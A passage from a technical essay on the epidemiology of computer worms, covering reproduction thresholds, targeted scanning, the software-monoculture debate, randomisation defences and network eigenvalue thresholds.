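Halving V also halves K, which slows the worm and may give defenders more time to respond. If one host starts the outbreak and nobody clears any machines, the worm reaches half of the vulnerable hosts after a time of ln(V) / K. For Code Red this is 7.1 hours, or 13.4 hours with half as many vulnerable hosts, and the six extra hours could allow many administrators to act. For Slammer, halving V extends the time only from 2.7 to 5.0 minutes. Many sites began to filter Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick for people but far too late to limit the number of infections.

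Moore and colleagues simulated automatic defences against a worm with 360,000 vulnerable hosts, where each infected host tried ten addresses a second. In one version, every host began to ignore an infected machine a fixed time after its infection. The worm stayed below 1% of the vulnerable hosts if that time was less than 20 minutes. This matches the R = 1 threshold, since 2^32 / (10 × 360,000) is 1,193 seconds, or about 20 minutes. With half as many vulnerable hosts, the defence could take about 40 minutes.

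Filters that recognised the worm's code did better, because a single detection was enough to block all copies. They could contain the simulated worm if they reacted within two hours, but had only two minutes to react to one making 1,000 tries a second. These limits assume that every host takes part. When only the 100 best-connected networks filtered traffic, they covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable hosts, but a worm making 100 tries a second still infected at least 18% of the hosts within a day.

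The effects of diversity and fast clearing therefore multiply. If every Code Red infection had lasted only an hour, R would have been 1.8, and halving the number of vulnerable hosts would have stopped the worm. To stop Slammer, defenders would have had to end each infection within 14 seconds, or 29 seconds if half as many hosts had been vulnerable.

### Patching and congestion during an outbreak

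The logistic curve assumes that V and s stay constant while the worm spreads. Zou and colleagues dropped both assumptions in their two-factor model. S, I and γ mean the same as in the SIR model, and J is the number of hosts ever infected. Let b be the rate at which one infected host infects any particular vulnerable host, which is s / 2^32 in the simple formula:

dS/dt = −b × S × I − μ × S × J

dI/dt = b × S × I − γ × I

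b = b0 × (1 − I/V)^η

The term μ × S × J is the rate at which owners patch machines that the worm hasn't reached. It rises with J because more people hear about the worm. In the last equation, the infection rate falls from its initial value b0 as scanning traffic clogs routers, and η sets the strength of this effect. If μ, γ and η are all zero, the model becomes the logistic curve.

Code Red's scanning traffic declined during its last hours on 19 July, before the worm was due to stop. A logistic curve levels off without falling, whereas in the two-factor model the number of infectious hosts, I, peaks and then drops. Zou and colleagues estimated that the worm had infected about 60% of the vulnerable hosts by 19:00 UTC, while Staniford and colleagues had concluded that it had found most of them by then.

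The model fits the shape of the curve better, but Zou and colleagues chose its parameters to match the data. They assumed a million vulnerable hosts, so 60% would be 600,000, far more than the 359,000 the monitors counted over the whole day. The evidence on clearing is also ambiguous. Zou and colleagues read from the plot in *Code-Red* that more than 150,000 infected hosts had gone quiet before midnight, but Moore, Shannon and Brown described only a few machines dropping out during the day, and most in the last hour. The 60% estimate is therefore much less certain than the decline in traffic.

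Slammer provides clearer evidence of congestion. After three minutes, its total scanning rate levelled off at about 55 million scans a second. That is about 730 a second for each of 75,000 hosts, down from 4,000 at the start. Congestion slowed the last part of the outbreak, but the worm infected over 90% of the vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

The patching term in the two-factor model matters more for diversity. The model assumes that owners patch in response to the number of infections, so a slower worm also leads to slower patching, and owners lose some of the time that diversity gains them. If they instead patch at a steady pace from the day a fix appears, they can use all of that time.

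### A larger address space

All the critical numbers above depend on IPv4 having only 2^32 addresses. Its successor, IPv6, has 2^128, and a standard local network alone has 2^64. A single machine scanning at Slammer's speed would need about 146 million years to try every address on one such network. If each infection lasts one day, the critical number is about 53 billion vulnerable hosts on that network, so a worm that guesses addresses uniformly at random dies out even in a complete monoculture.

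This protection doesn't cover a machine that also has a public IPv4 address, because a worm can still find it there. It also doesn't apply to a worm that gets its targets from a list, an infected machine's records or patterns in how administrators assign addresses. For such a worm, the chance that a try succeeds is no longer V divided by the size of the address space.

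## 2001 to 2017: worms that choose their targets

Multiplying R0 by the vulnerable share v is correct only if a share v of an infected host's contacts lands on vulnerable hosts. Write q for the share that actually does. Then

R = q × R0

Under random mixing, q equals v. A worm that selects its targets can raise q even if no one changes their software. Lecture slides by Savage list both target selection and the density of vulnerable hosts as factors in the likelihood that an infection attempt succeeds, which is separate from how often the worm makes attempts.

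### Local preference

Code Red II appeared on 4 August 2001 and exploited the same web server flaw as Code Red, but its code was unrelated. According to Staniford and colleagues, half of its tries went to addresses with the same first byte as the infected machine's own address, three eighths to addresses with the same first two bytes, and one eighth to addresses anywhere on the Internet. An IPv4 address has four bytes, so a block with the same first two bytes contains 65,536 addresses. A university or large company might hold an entire block.

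Such a preference speeds up a worm only if vulnerable hosts are close to one another. Chen, Chen and Ji proved in *Understanding Localized-Scanning Worms* that the preference slows the worm if every block has equally many vulnerable hosts, because the worm concentrates its attempts on blocks where fewer targets remain. The preference speeds the worm up if the blocks with the most infected hosts also have the most vulnerable hosts left. Real populations are closer to the second case. For example, 80% of Witty's victims were in 2.4% of all two-byte blocks. One likely reason is that administrators install the same systems and applications throughout a network to make it easier to manage.

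### The clustering calculation

Suppose an infected host makes four effective contacts, meaning contacts that would infect any vulnerable host, so R0 is 4. If the attack works on 5% of all hosts and mixing is random, R is 0.2 and the worm dies out quickly.

Now suppose that the vulnerable product runs on 90% of the hosts in the organisations that use it. About one organisation in 18 would then have standardised on it, with no users elsewhere. If a share h of an infected host's contacts stays inside its own organisation and the rest are random, then

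q = 0.9 × h + 0.05 × (1 − h)

R = 4 × (0.05 + 0.85 × h)

R passes 1 when h is about 24%. The table also shows what happens if organisations split the same machines evenly among two or five variants with no shared flaws. The worldwide vulnerable share is 5% throughout.

| Contacts inside the organisation (h) | R, one variant (90% vulnerable) | R, two variants (45%) | R, five variants (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
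| 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 24% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

A small worldwide market share therefore doesn't mean that a product's users are safe. Even 18 equally common products, far more than an R0 of 4 would seem to require, give little protection if each organisation uses only one of them. Diversity still stops a worm if it exists among the hosts that contact one another most. Researchers later treated the placement of variants among neighbouring hosts as a graph-colouring problem.

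R in the table describes early growth, but a worm with an R above 1 that mostly attacks its neighbours would usually keep spreading after it had infected most of them. Suppose each organisation has 1,000 hosts, 900 of them vulnerable, and h is 90%. Inside the first organisation R is 3.24, and the final-size equation gives about 860 infected hosts. Each of these makes 0.4 contacts outside, and 5% of those find a vulnerable host, so the first outbreak causes about 17 infections in other organisations. Some of these will die out by chance, but enough will start outbreaks to keep the worm going. If every one started an outbreak, more than 99.4% of contacts would have to stay inside to confine the worm to about one organisation.

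### How clustered vulnerable hosts are

Chen and Ji, in *An Information-Theoretic View of Network-Aware Malware Attacks*, measured clustering with a non-uniformity factor, β. Divide the address space into m equal blocks and let p_i be the share of all vulnerable hosts that are in block i. Then

β = m × Σ p_i²

The factor, β, is the density of vulnerable hosts in the average vulnerable host's own block divided by the density in the whole address space. It is 1 if the hosts are evenly spread and m, the number of blocks, if they all sit in one block. Chen and Ji calculated it for five data sets: Witty's victims, a sample of web servers, and three collections of addresses that had sent attacks or other unwanted traffic. For two-byte blocks, β ranged from 31 to 127. When they separated one collection by the type of service under attack, β ranged from 72 to 416.

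Most of these data sets record addresses that sent hostile traffic, which only approximate the set of vulnerable hosts. A machine that changes its address within one provider's block also counts several times, so the figures may overstate clustering. But even a β of 10 would matter a great deal.

If infected hosts are spread in the same way as vulnerable ones, a worm that sends a share a of its tries to its own block and the rest at random initially grows faster than a random scanner by a factor of

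1 − a + a × β

Code Red II had two levels of preference, so each gets its own term. For the addresses that attacked web servers, β is 7.9 for one-byte blocks and 153 for two-byte blocks, and the factor is

1/8 + 1/2 × 7.9 + 3/8 × 153 = 62

If each infection had lasted one hour and half as many hosts had been vulnerable, Code Red would have had an R of 0.9 and died out. Code Red II's preference for nearby addresses, with the same clustering of vulnerable hosts, would have raised the initial R to about 55.

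The factor applies only until a worm has infected the vulnerable hosts in its own block. With 180,000 vulnerable hosts and a β of 153, the average vulnerable host shares its block with about 420 others, and a worm with an R of 55 infects them all within a few rounds. In Chen and Ji's simulations, a worm with Code Red's scanning rate took ten hours to infect 99% of vulnerable hosts by random scanning. One that sent half its tries to its two-byte block and a quarter to its one-byte block took about an hour, a tenth of the time, although by the formula its initial growth rate was about 79 times as high.

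### Scanning weighted by where vulnerable hosts are

Local preference exploits clusters without knowing where they are. An attacker who does know can send more tries to the densest blocks, a method called importance scanning. Chen and Ji, in *Optimal worm-scanning method using vulnerable-host distributions*, give a general formula for the number of hosts that one infected host initially infects per second. With s for tries per second, V for the number of vulnerable hosts and p_i as above, let t_i be the share of tries that the worm sends to block i and n_i the number of addresses in the block:

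K = s × V × Σ p_i × t_i / n_i

The sum measures how well the tries overlap with the vulnerable hosts. If the worm tries all addresses equally, the expression reduces to s × V / 2^32, the random-scanning formula. K is highest if every try goes to the block with the greatest density of vulnerable hosts. The worm would then have to track which block is densest as it infects more machines, so Chen and Ji also studied a simpler version that distributes tries in fixed proportion to density.

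They simulated this version with 12,000 vulnerable hosts, clustered like Witty's victims, and 1,200 tries a second. Random scanning took 46.3 minutes to infect 90% of the hosts. Giving the worm the number of vulnerable hosts in each one-byte block cut this to 6.6 minutes, and giving it the number in each two-byte block cut it to 1.6 minutes. The total number of vulnerable hosts was the same in all three cases, so the number of machines running a product is a poor guide to how fast a worm can spread among them.

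### Hit lists

In the limit, each block contains a single address and the attacker knows which ones are vulnerable. Every try then finds a vulnerable host, and Chen and Ji's formula reduces to K = s. In terms of the reproduction number, q is 1 and v drops out:

R = R0

With an R0 of 4 and 1% of hosts vulnerable, R is 0.04 under random mixing and 4 if the worm has a perfect list of vulnerable hosts. With the list, the worm can reach practically all of the vulnerable hosts, although they are only 1% of the population. No amount of diversity produces herd immunity in this case. Diversity only reduces the number of victims per attack and makes the attacker find out which software each host runs.

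Real lists would be less accurate. Staniford and colleagues considered a list of all 12.6 million web servers then on the Internet, of which about 26% would have been vulnerable to a new flaw in Microsoft's IIS. For that list q is 0.26, whereas fewer than one in a thousand random addresses would have led to a vulnerable server. They estimated from connection speeds that a worm with the list could infect nearly all the vulnerable servers in less than 30 seconds, but nobody has tested this on the Internet. Diversity still helps against an inaccurate list, because q is proportional to the vulnerable product's share of the listed machines.

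A short list used only to start an outbreak gives the worm many seeds and lets it skip the slow beginning, but R returns to its usual value once the list runs out. In a simulation by Staniford and colleagues with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm making 100 tries a second took just under an hour to infect nearly all of them. It took about 15 minutes when it started with 10,000 addresses and its copies duplicated less of each other's work.

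### Topological worms

A topological worm finds its next targets in information on the infected machine, such as an address book, stored web links or a list of peers. It therefore spreads along a contact network, and q is the chance that a vulnerable host's contact is also vulnerable. If the vulnerable software creates the links, q can be far higher than v.

File-sharing networks are the clearest example Staniford and colleagues give. Every member has to run the same protocol, and they thought it plausible that one program would dominate. A flaw in that program might affect only a small percentage of the world's computers but almost every computer an infected member contacts. A worm exploiting the flaw could also travel inside ordinary file transfers, which would make it hard to notice. They argued that such a worm could have infected more than ten million hosts at the time. The network's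 members would need several independent programs for the same protocol to protect it, and variety among computers outside the network would make no difference.

Web traffic leaves more room for diversity. Staniford and colleagues described a hypothetical worm that passes from web servers to visitors' browsers and from those browsers to other servers, using one flaw in each. Suppose an infected server would infect A browsers if all browsers were vulnerable, and an infected browser would infect B servers if all servers were. If the vulnerable shares are v1 for browsers and v2 for servers, and visits are otherwise random, one round trip multiplies the number of infected servers by

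v1 × A × v2 × B

The worm dies out if this product is below 1. Browser diversity therefore protects servers as well, and halving the vulnerable share of browsers has the same effect on the threshold as halving the vulnerable share of servers.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted its victims' files, struck on 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. WannaCry hit Britain's National Health Service (NHS) particularly hard, although the NHS was not its specific target. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* summarises the effect on the trusts that run NHS services in England.

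The audit supports the idea that vulnerable hosts cluster inside organisations. According to its findings, as reproduced by NIK, Poland's state audit office, all the infected trusts had the same Windows vulnerability. The Herald reported that the affected systems mostly ran Windows 7, and that NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had assessed the security of 88 of England's 236 trusts before the attack and found that none passed. For this worm, patched and unpatched copies of Windows are different variants, so patching matters as much as the choice of product.

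These findings are much weaker evidence about mixing. Any worm that exploits a single flaw would infect trusts that share that flaw, whether it scans locally or at random. To estimate h, investigators would need to know which machine infected which, or at least how many infections came from inside each trust. A comparison between uniform and mixed networks with similar exposure would also help. The worldwide total doesn't show how far the outbreak would have spread, because a researcher activated a kill switch on the first evening.

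NotPetya, which followed later in 2017, is even weaker evidence. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a paper about worms that devise a new attack for each host, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues put NotPetya's damage at over $10 billion and note that it exploited the same vulnerability as WannaCry, months after a patch was available. This suggests that many organisations still had vulnerable machines, but neither the damage nor the date of the patch shows which machines contacted each other. Both worms are compatible with the clustering calculation, but they don't provide a measurement of it.

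### Segmentation and hidden addresses

Defenders can also respond to targeting with segmentation, which divides a network into parts and blocks most connections between them. In the example with one variant per organisation and half of all contacts inside the organisation, R is 1.9, of which inside contacts account for 1.8. Blocking more than half of those inside contacts brings R below 1 without any new software.

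WannaCry offers some support for this. HFMA reports that the auditors found that better management of Internet-facing firewalls would have prevented infection even on unpatched machines. That finding is hypothetical and concerns the outer boundary. Defending the boundary may not be enough. Nimda, a worm of September 2001, spread in at least five ways, including by e-mail, which many firewalls let through, and Staniford and colleagues report that it spread extensively behind firewalls.

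Inside a network, defenders can cut off machines that scan. Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, developed algorithms for network hardware that can stop a scanning host after fewer than ten scans, with few false alarms. Limiting each infected host to nine scans keeps R below 1 if fewer than one address in nine is vulnerable. In a block of 256 addresses with 90 vulnerable machines, nine random scans would still infect about three. Dividing those machines evenly among four variants would reduce R to 0.8, so adding diversity can stop a worm that containment alone would not. A worm with an accurate list of targets might not trigger the alarm, because it makes few failed attempts.

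Partial protection does little to slow a worm that exploits the clustering of hosts. Chen and Ji calculated that with a β of 50, even a defence that works perfectly on every host it covers would have to cover 98% of hosts to slow such a worm to the speed of a random scanner.

Another option is to remove the clusters. Chen and Ji modelled this as a game in which the defender distributes an application over the address space and the attacker then distributes the tries. The defender's best strategy is to spread the application evenly. Every block then has the same density, so an attacker who knows only the densities can do no better than random scanning. Chen and Ji acknowledged that nobody controls placement across the whole Internet, but an administrator can spread an application evenly within one organisation. This restores random mixing only among that organisation's own hosts. If 90% of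 them run the same product, v is 90% there and an even layout will not stop the worm.

Chen and Ji doubted that IPv6's larger address space would help if hosts remained clustered. They extrapolated a β of about 100,000 within a standard local network and found that a worm scanning at Slammer's speed could initially spread faster than Code Red had. Their calculation assumes 100 million vulnerable hosts on that one network, which is unrealistic. For one-day infections, a β of 100,000 lowers the critical number from 53 billion to 530,000, still far more hosts than an ordinary local network has.

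How administrators assign addresses to their machines matters more. If they put all the machines in one known range of 2^32 addresses, a worm has to search a space no larger than IPv4, and the critical number falls to 12, the same as for Slammer. The Morris worm, the original Internet worm, got its targets' addresses from the machines it infected because addresses in use were too sparse to find by guessing. Segmentation still works against such a worm, since a blocked connection fails no matter how the worm found the address.

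## 2003 to 2011: the dispute over software monoculture

In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security experts argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's market share was a danger to society. At the time, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. The paper distinguished two kinds of serious attack. One hits a unique and indispensable computer, such as the one that handles emergency calls, which a government can protect by spending enough money. The other is a cascade failure, in which every compromised machine attacks the next. Spare machines don't help against a cascade if they have the same flaw. The experts recommended using several kinds of computer, just as a farmer can grow several crops to avoid losing everything to one blight.

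They didn't expect the market to correct this. Microsoft had tied its applications to Windows through undocumented interfaces, so anyone who left Windows also had to give up Office. The group thought this integration made the software dangerously complex, and estimated that Microsoft's products would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. They based this estimate on a rule of thumb about code size, not a count of flaws.

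"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" argued that splitting Microsoft in two would only create two monopolies. It called on governments to make the company publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems. It also proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or a government, which it said "would moot monoculture risk".

The cap is far too weak to stop worms. It brings R below 1 only if R0 is below 2, and the R0 of Code Red and Slammer was far higher. The cap also applies to an industry as a whole, so half of all banks could run nothing but Windows, and software diversity would not slow a worm inside one of them. But the cap does limit how many machines a single flaw can disable, and much of the group's argument was about keeping some systems working.

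Geer said he lost his job because of the paper. His employer, @Stake, was a security company that did business with Microsoft. According to eWeek, both companies denied that Microsoft had been involved.

### How alike Windows machines were

Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, denied that there was a monoculture. In the 2004 debate, Geer quoted Ranum's argument that Windows machines differ in their settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus signatures, and that nobody will ever make them all the same. Ranum (2005) called the whole concept "ridiculous" in a mailing-list post. Charney, Geer's opponent in the debate, also argued that there was more diversity within Windows than most people thought, according to Ed Felten's account, which *The monoculture debate* quotes.

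Such differences lower the vulnerable share v whenever they block an attack. If 94% of hosts run Windows and R0 is 4, then patches, settings and firewalls have to protect about 73% of the Windows machines to bring v down to 25%. However, the worm measurements already include this variety. Code Red infected the machines that nothing had protected, and there were still far more of them than it took for the worm to spread.

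In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, Mike Gunderloy questioned the link between software's popularity and attacks on it. The web server Apache ran more sites than Microsoft's IIS, and the name server BIND and the mail program sendmail were more widespread on the Internet than any Microsoft product, yet he knew of no similar worms against them. He attributed the attacks on Microsoft's products to shoddy code and hostility to the company. His examples are weak, because the Morris worm of 1988 used sendmail's debugging mode, as Coffee (2006) recounts in *Theres More than One Monoculture*, and the Slapper worm infected Linux machines running Apache in 2002. Gunderloy was right that market share alone doesn't determine how often attackers find a usable flaw, but once they find one, the quality of the rest of the code doesn't affect the epidemic threshold.

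### Two or three products

Charney also argued that a 50/50 split between two operating systems would achieve little, because attackers would learn to write attacks for both. Bradner (2004) agreed that ten unrelated operating systems would leave only about 10% of an organisation at risk from one flaw, but thought it nearly impossible to find more than three. One contributor to *Diversity as defense* (2004), a thread on a network operators' mailing list, put the chance that a Windows exploit would work on a given target at 86%, and said that adding a Linux exploit would raise it to well over 90%.

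The critics are right about the threshold, because even three equally common products would not stop the spread of a worm with an R0 above 3, or above 1.5 if it attacks two of them.

Charney also argued that an attack can bring down a network without infecting many machines. Slammer, he noted, infected fewer than 0.2% of the machines on the Internet. Measurements of Slammer's traffic support him, since half as many infected hosts could still have sent nearly three times as many scans as the congested network carried. A second database product with half the market would therefore have spared thousands of servers but would not have prevented the congestion.

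### What several systems cost

In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith compared companies to airlines, which fly few types of aircraft to save money although one design defect could ground the whole fleet. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that staff who run two operating systems must watch for flaws in both. Gunderloy asked whether a company's staff could really secure eight web servers and five databases better than one of each. Coffee thought carelessness among developers, administrators and users was the more dangerous monoculture, and that mixing platforms would probably make it worse.

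These arguments are about cost, but they are also relevant to the epidemic threshold. Splitting the hosts evenly between two products halves the share vulnerable to a given worm. If the same staff then take twice as long to clean each machine, R does not change. None of the critics measured how much a second product slows staff down.

A uniform population might even respond faster. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed in *Application Communities* that identical copies of a program watch for attacks together and warn one another. An alarm from one copy is useful to all the others because they share the same flaw. Against Slammer, though, such a system would have had only seconds to act.

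Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) argued that users of a popular product face a "monoculture penalty", because the product attracts attackers and worms spread easily among its many users. They may accept this in return for compatibility, and the result could even be efficient. But each new user raises the penalty for everyone else and has no reason to take that into account. Mark Stamp's article in Communications of the ACM called this a tragedy of the commons. He also warned that making software companies liable for flaws, a popular proposal, might favour the richest companies and reduce diversity further.

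Switching software protects other people more when the population is close to the epidemic threshold. Suppose a worm has an R0 of 4 when every host is vulnerable, and 5% of all hosts switch from a vulnerable product to one the worm can't infect. If every host was vulnerable before, the share infected falls from 98% to 93%, and nearly all the hosts saved are ones that switched. If 30% were vulnerable, the switch brings the population down to the threshold and prevents an outbreak that would have infected 9% of all hosts. Fewer than a fifth of the hosts saved in that case are ones that switched.

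### More ways in

In October 2007, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell held a workshop on the risks of the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes configuration attacks, which exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine, from technology attacks, which exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture reduces configuration attacks, because experts can prepare one locked-down configuration for everybody, but it makes technology attacks worse.

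Trust attacks exploit the access that machines inside an organisation give one another. Diversity helps the intruder in these attacks, who can break into whichever machine has a usable flaw and reach the rest from there. A worm that spreads this way can infect the other machines whatever software they run, so the vulnerable share inside the organisation is close to 100%.

Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops, add automatically generated diversity and reduce the trust between machines. Their advice depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind. They believed this, but the workshop had no data on it.

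The table shows the intruder's chances separately from the worm's. Suppose that each product has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use, independently of the others. The products have equal shares of the hosts, mixing is random, and the attacker's worm exploits every usable flaw. The last two columns are averages over all cases, including those with no flaw, and don't account for the chance that the worm dies out at random.

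| Products | Chance of at least one way in | Chance that every host is vulnerable | Average share infected, R0 = 4 | Average share infected, R0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | practically zero | 0.9% | 10% |

An intruder who needs only one foothold benefits from every added product. Geer's group worried about everything failing at once, and even a second product makes that much less likely. With an R0 of 4, five products also provide herd immunity against a worm with a single exploit, and the average loss falls by three quarters. With an R0 of 100, the average loss doesn't fall at all, because successful attacks become more frequent as each one reaches fewer hosts. In that case, diversity is worthwhile only to someone for whom losing every machine at once is much worse than losing a tenth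 of them on ten occasions.

Schneier was one of the seven authors in 2003. When he and Ranum revisited the question in 2010, he gave up much of the original argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He still thought monoculture was dangerous, but he now accepted that computers differ more than potatoes do, that diversity is expensive, and that "two is little better than one". He even considered a diverse network less secure, because an intruder can attack its weakest component. He preferred to put the effort into protecting existing systems.

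He cited the Storm worm as evidence that software was already varied, since it had reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. But filters and quick clean-up could have kept the outbreak small even if most machines were vulnerable.

Ranum had changed his mind less. According to Securosis's summary of the exchange, he argued that people patch at different rates, that many systems are only loosely connected, that the biological analogies are poor, and that the Internet had kept running through 15 years of constant break-ins.

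### Many variants of one product

Schneier contrasted two operating systems with the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America. Automated diversity aims to produce that many variants from a single program. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley proposed it in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997). *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) describes their ideas for how a tool could vary a program by adding or deleting code that does nothing, reordering instructions or changing how the program allocates memory. Users would see the same program on every machine, so staff would not have to learn several products.

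Address-space randomisation became the most widely used form of software diversity. Many attacks write past the end of the memory reserved for some input and make the program jump to an address the attacker has chosen, so the attacker has to know where the useful code is. Randomisation puts that code somewhere different on each machine, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues measured how much protection randomisation gave. On 32-bit Linux, a security patch called PaX randomised the location of shared code with 16 bits, which gives 65,536 possible positions. The Apache web server replaced each crashed process with one that had the same layout, so an attacker could keep guessing. The researchers' attack took 216 seconds on average. They concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of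 randomisation was to slow the spread of worms slightly. The delay would hardly have mattered for a worm like Code Red, since each infected machine initially took about half an hour to find its next victim.

If a crashed program instead stays down, each contact gets only one guess, and R falls by a factor of 65,536. A worm with Slammer's R of 6,000 would then have an R of 0.09 and die out, even if every host ran the same product. But each infected host would still crash nearly 6,000 others in a day. Birman and Schneider warned the Air Force that randomisation turns break-ins into outages, which a military system may not be able to tolerate either.

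Later 64-bit systems can randomize many more bits of an address. With 28 random bits, the usual number for shared code on 64-bit Linux, the same guessing attack would take about ten days. Attackers have therefore looked for other flaws that reveal an address, so that they don't have to guess.

Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would include this kind of diversity, and eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication". The epidemic threshold supports him only in part, because Vista at first randomised the operating system but not the applications that ran on it, and randomisation does nothing against flaws in a shared protocol or in a web standard such as JavaScript. Stamp made the same point about protocols, which every correct variant has to follow, including their mistakes.

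### Whether different products fail separately

The table above assumes that flaws in different products are independent, but experience with fault-tolerant software gave reason to doubt this. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority result. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman note that later experiments did not find the independent failures its designers had hoped for. Geer himself described a case in which attacks on network-management software affected products from many vendors, nearly all of which relied on the same compiler for a complicated data format.

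In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities shared between operating systems, using roughly 15 years of records on 11 systems in the US National Vulnerability Database. They found that several combinations of systems had few in common. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman describe a similar analysis of 2,270 vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems over 18 years. In that analysis, the best set of four was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003, whichever type of vulnerability mattered most.

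These studies were about replicated servers, where one organisation runs several copies of a service and needs most of them to survive. They support the assumption that well-chosen products mostly fail separately, but they don't show that the products people use are well chosen. A list of published flaws also leaves out those that only attackers know.

Hernandez-Castro and Rossman also proposed a measure of how diverse a market is. If p_i is the market share of product i, the effective number of products is

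D = exp(−Σ p_i × ln p_i)

which equals k for k equally common products. For desktop operating systems in June 2013, D was 1.39 if all versions of Windows counted as one product and 3.97 if every version counted separately. They thought the true value was closer to the lower figure, because versions share millions of lines of code. The 500 fastest supercomputers, most of which ran Linux, scored even lower, at 1.27.

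D is a poor guide to herd immunity, however, because the threshold for a worm with one exploit depends on the largest market share. If one product has half the market and 50 others have 1% each, D is about 14. Half of all hosts are still vulnerable to a worm that attacks the leading product, the same as in a market with two equal products.

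## 2003 to 2013: one threshold for any network

The thresholds for random mixing and for random networks with given degrees both describe an average network. A company has one particular network, and two networks with the same degrees can behave differently if the hubs are neighbours in one and far apart in the other. In 2003, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed a threshold that applies to any fixed network. It is for the SIS model, in which cleaned hosts can catch the worm again.

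### The largest eigenvalue

The adjacency matrix of a network, A, is a table with one row and one column for each host. An entry is 1 if the two hosts are linked and 0 if they aren't. Multiplying A by a list of numbers, one per host, replaces each host's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. For certain lists, this multiplies every number by the same factor, which is an eigenvalue of A. If we keep multiplying any list of positive numbers by A, the numbers eventually grow by an average factor of λ1, the largest eigenvalue, per step.

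One example is a hub linked to four leaves, which are hosts with no other links. If the hub starts with a 2 and each leaf with a 1, one multiplication gives the hub 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each leaf 2. Every number has doubled, so λ1 is 2. If every host in a network has d links, multiplication turns a list of ones into a list of d's, so λ1 is d. In other networks, λ1 lies between the average degree and the largest degree.

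With r for the rate at which a link transmits and γ for the clearing rate, the ratio r/γ is the spreading rate, written λ in the scale-free threshold. Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), the full version of the 2003 work, showed that the infection dies out exponentially fast if

r/γ < 1/λ1

To see why, let x_i be the probability that host i is infected:

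dx_i/dt = r × (1 − x_i) × Σ A_ij × x_j − γ × x_i

The sum runs over all hosts j and counts only the neighbours of i. When infection is rare, 1 − x_i is close to 1 and we can drop it. If the x_i are also in proportion to the list that belongs to λ1, the sum equals λ1 × x_i, and the equation becomes

dx_i/dt = (r × λ1 − γ) × x_i

Every other pattern of infection grows more slowly or shrinks faster. The infection therefore fades if r × λ1 is less than γ. Dropping the factor 1 − x_i can only overestimate the spread, so the infection also fades in the full equation under the same condition. Xu and colleagues used this comparison to show that the condition still holds when the two rates change over time, with their long-run averages in place of r and γ. Their result applies when the network is fixed and all hosts have the same clearing rate.

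The equation treats the infections of neighbouring hosts as independent, although neighbours infect each other. Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley proved the condition without this assumption in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics* (2005). In a finite SIS network, every infection eventually dies out by chance, so they asked how long that takes. Below the threshold, the average lifetime of an infection on n hosts, measured in average clearing times, is at most

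(ln n + 1) / (1 − λ1 × r/γ)

With 100,000 hosts, a clearing time of one day and a spreading rate at 80% of the threshold, the worm disappears within 63 days on average.

Their condition for long survival is that every group of up to m hosts has, on average, more than γ/r links per member to hosts outside the group. Whichever hosts it occupies, the worm then infects new ones faster than defenders clear the old ones until it holds m hosts, and its expected lifetime grows exponentially with m. The two conditions nearly coincide on random graphs and on networks where every host is linked to every other, but they are far apart on networks with large hubs.

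### Outbreaks in which cleaned hosts stay patched

Draief and colleagues found a related bound for the SIR model. Let T again be the chance that an infected host ever transmits the worm along a given link. If T × λ1 is below 1, the expected number of hosts ever infected is at most

√(n × seeds) / (1 − T × λ1)

With a million hosts, one seed and T × λ1 = 0.5, the bound is 2,000 hosts, or 0.2%. If all hosts have the same number of links, the bound drops to seeds / (1 − T × λ1), which is two hosts in this example.

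A value above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak, however. On a ring, every host has two links and λ1 is 2. If T is 0.9, T × λ1 is 1.8, but the worm can spread in only two directions from the first infected host, and it infects an average of nine hosts in each direction before it stops. The average outbreak is therefore 19 hosts, including the first, however large the ring is.

### How a hub keeps an infection alive

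A star, which is a hub with n leaves, has a λ1 of √n, for the same reason that four leaves gave 2. During one infection, the hub infects about n × r/γ leaves, and each has about an r/γ chance of reinfecting the hub after someone has cleaned it. Going from the hub to the leaves and back multiplies the infection by n × (r/γ)², which exceeds 1 when r/γ is above 1/√n.

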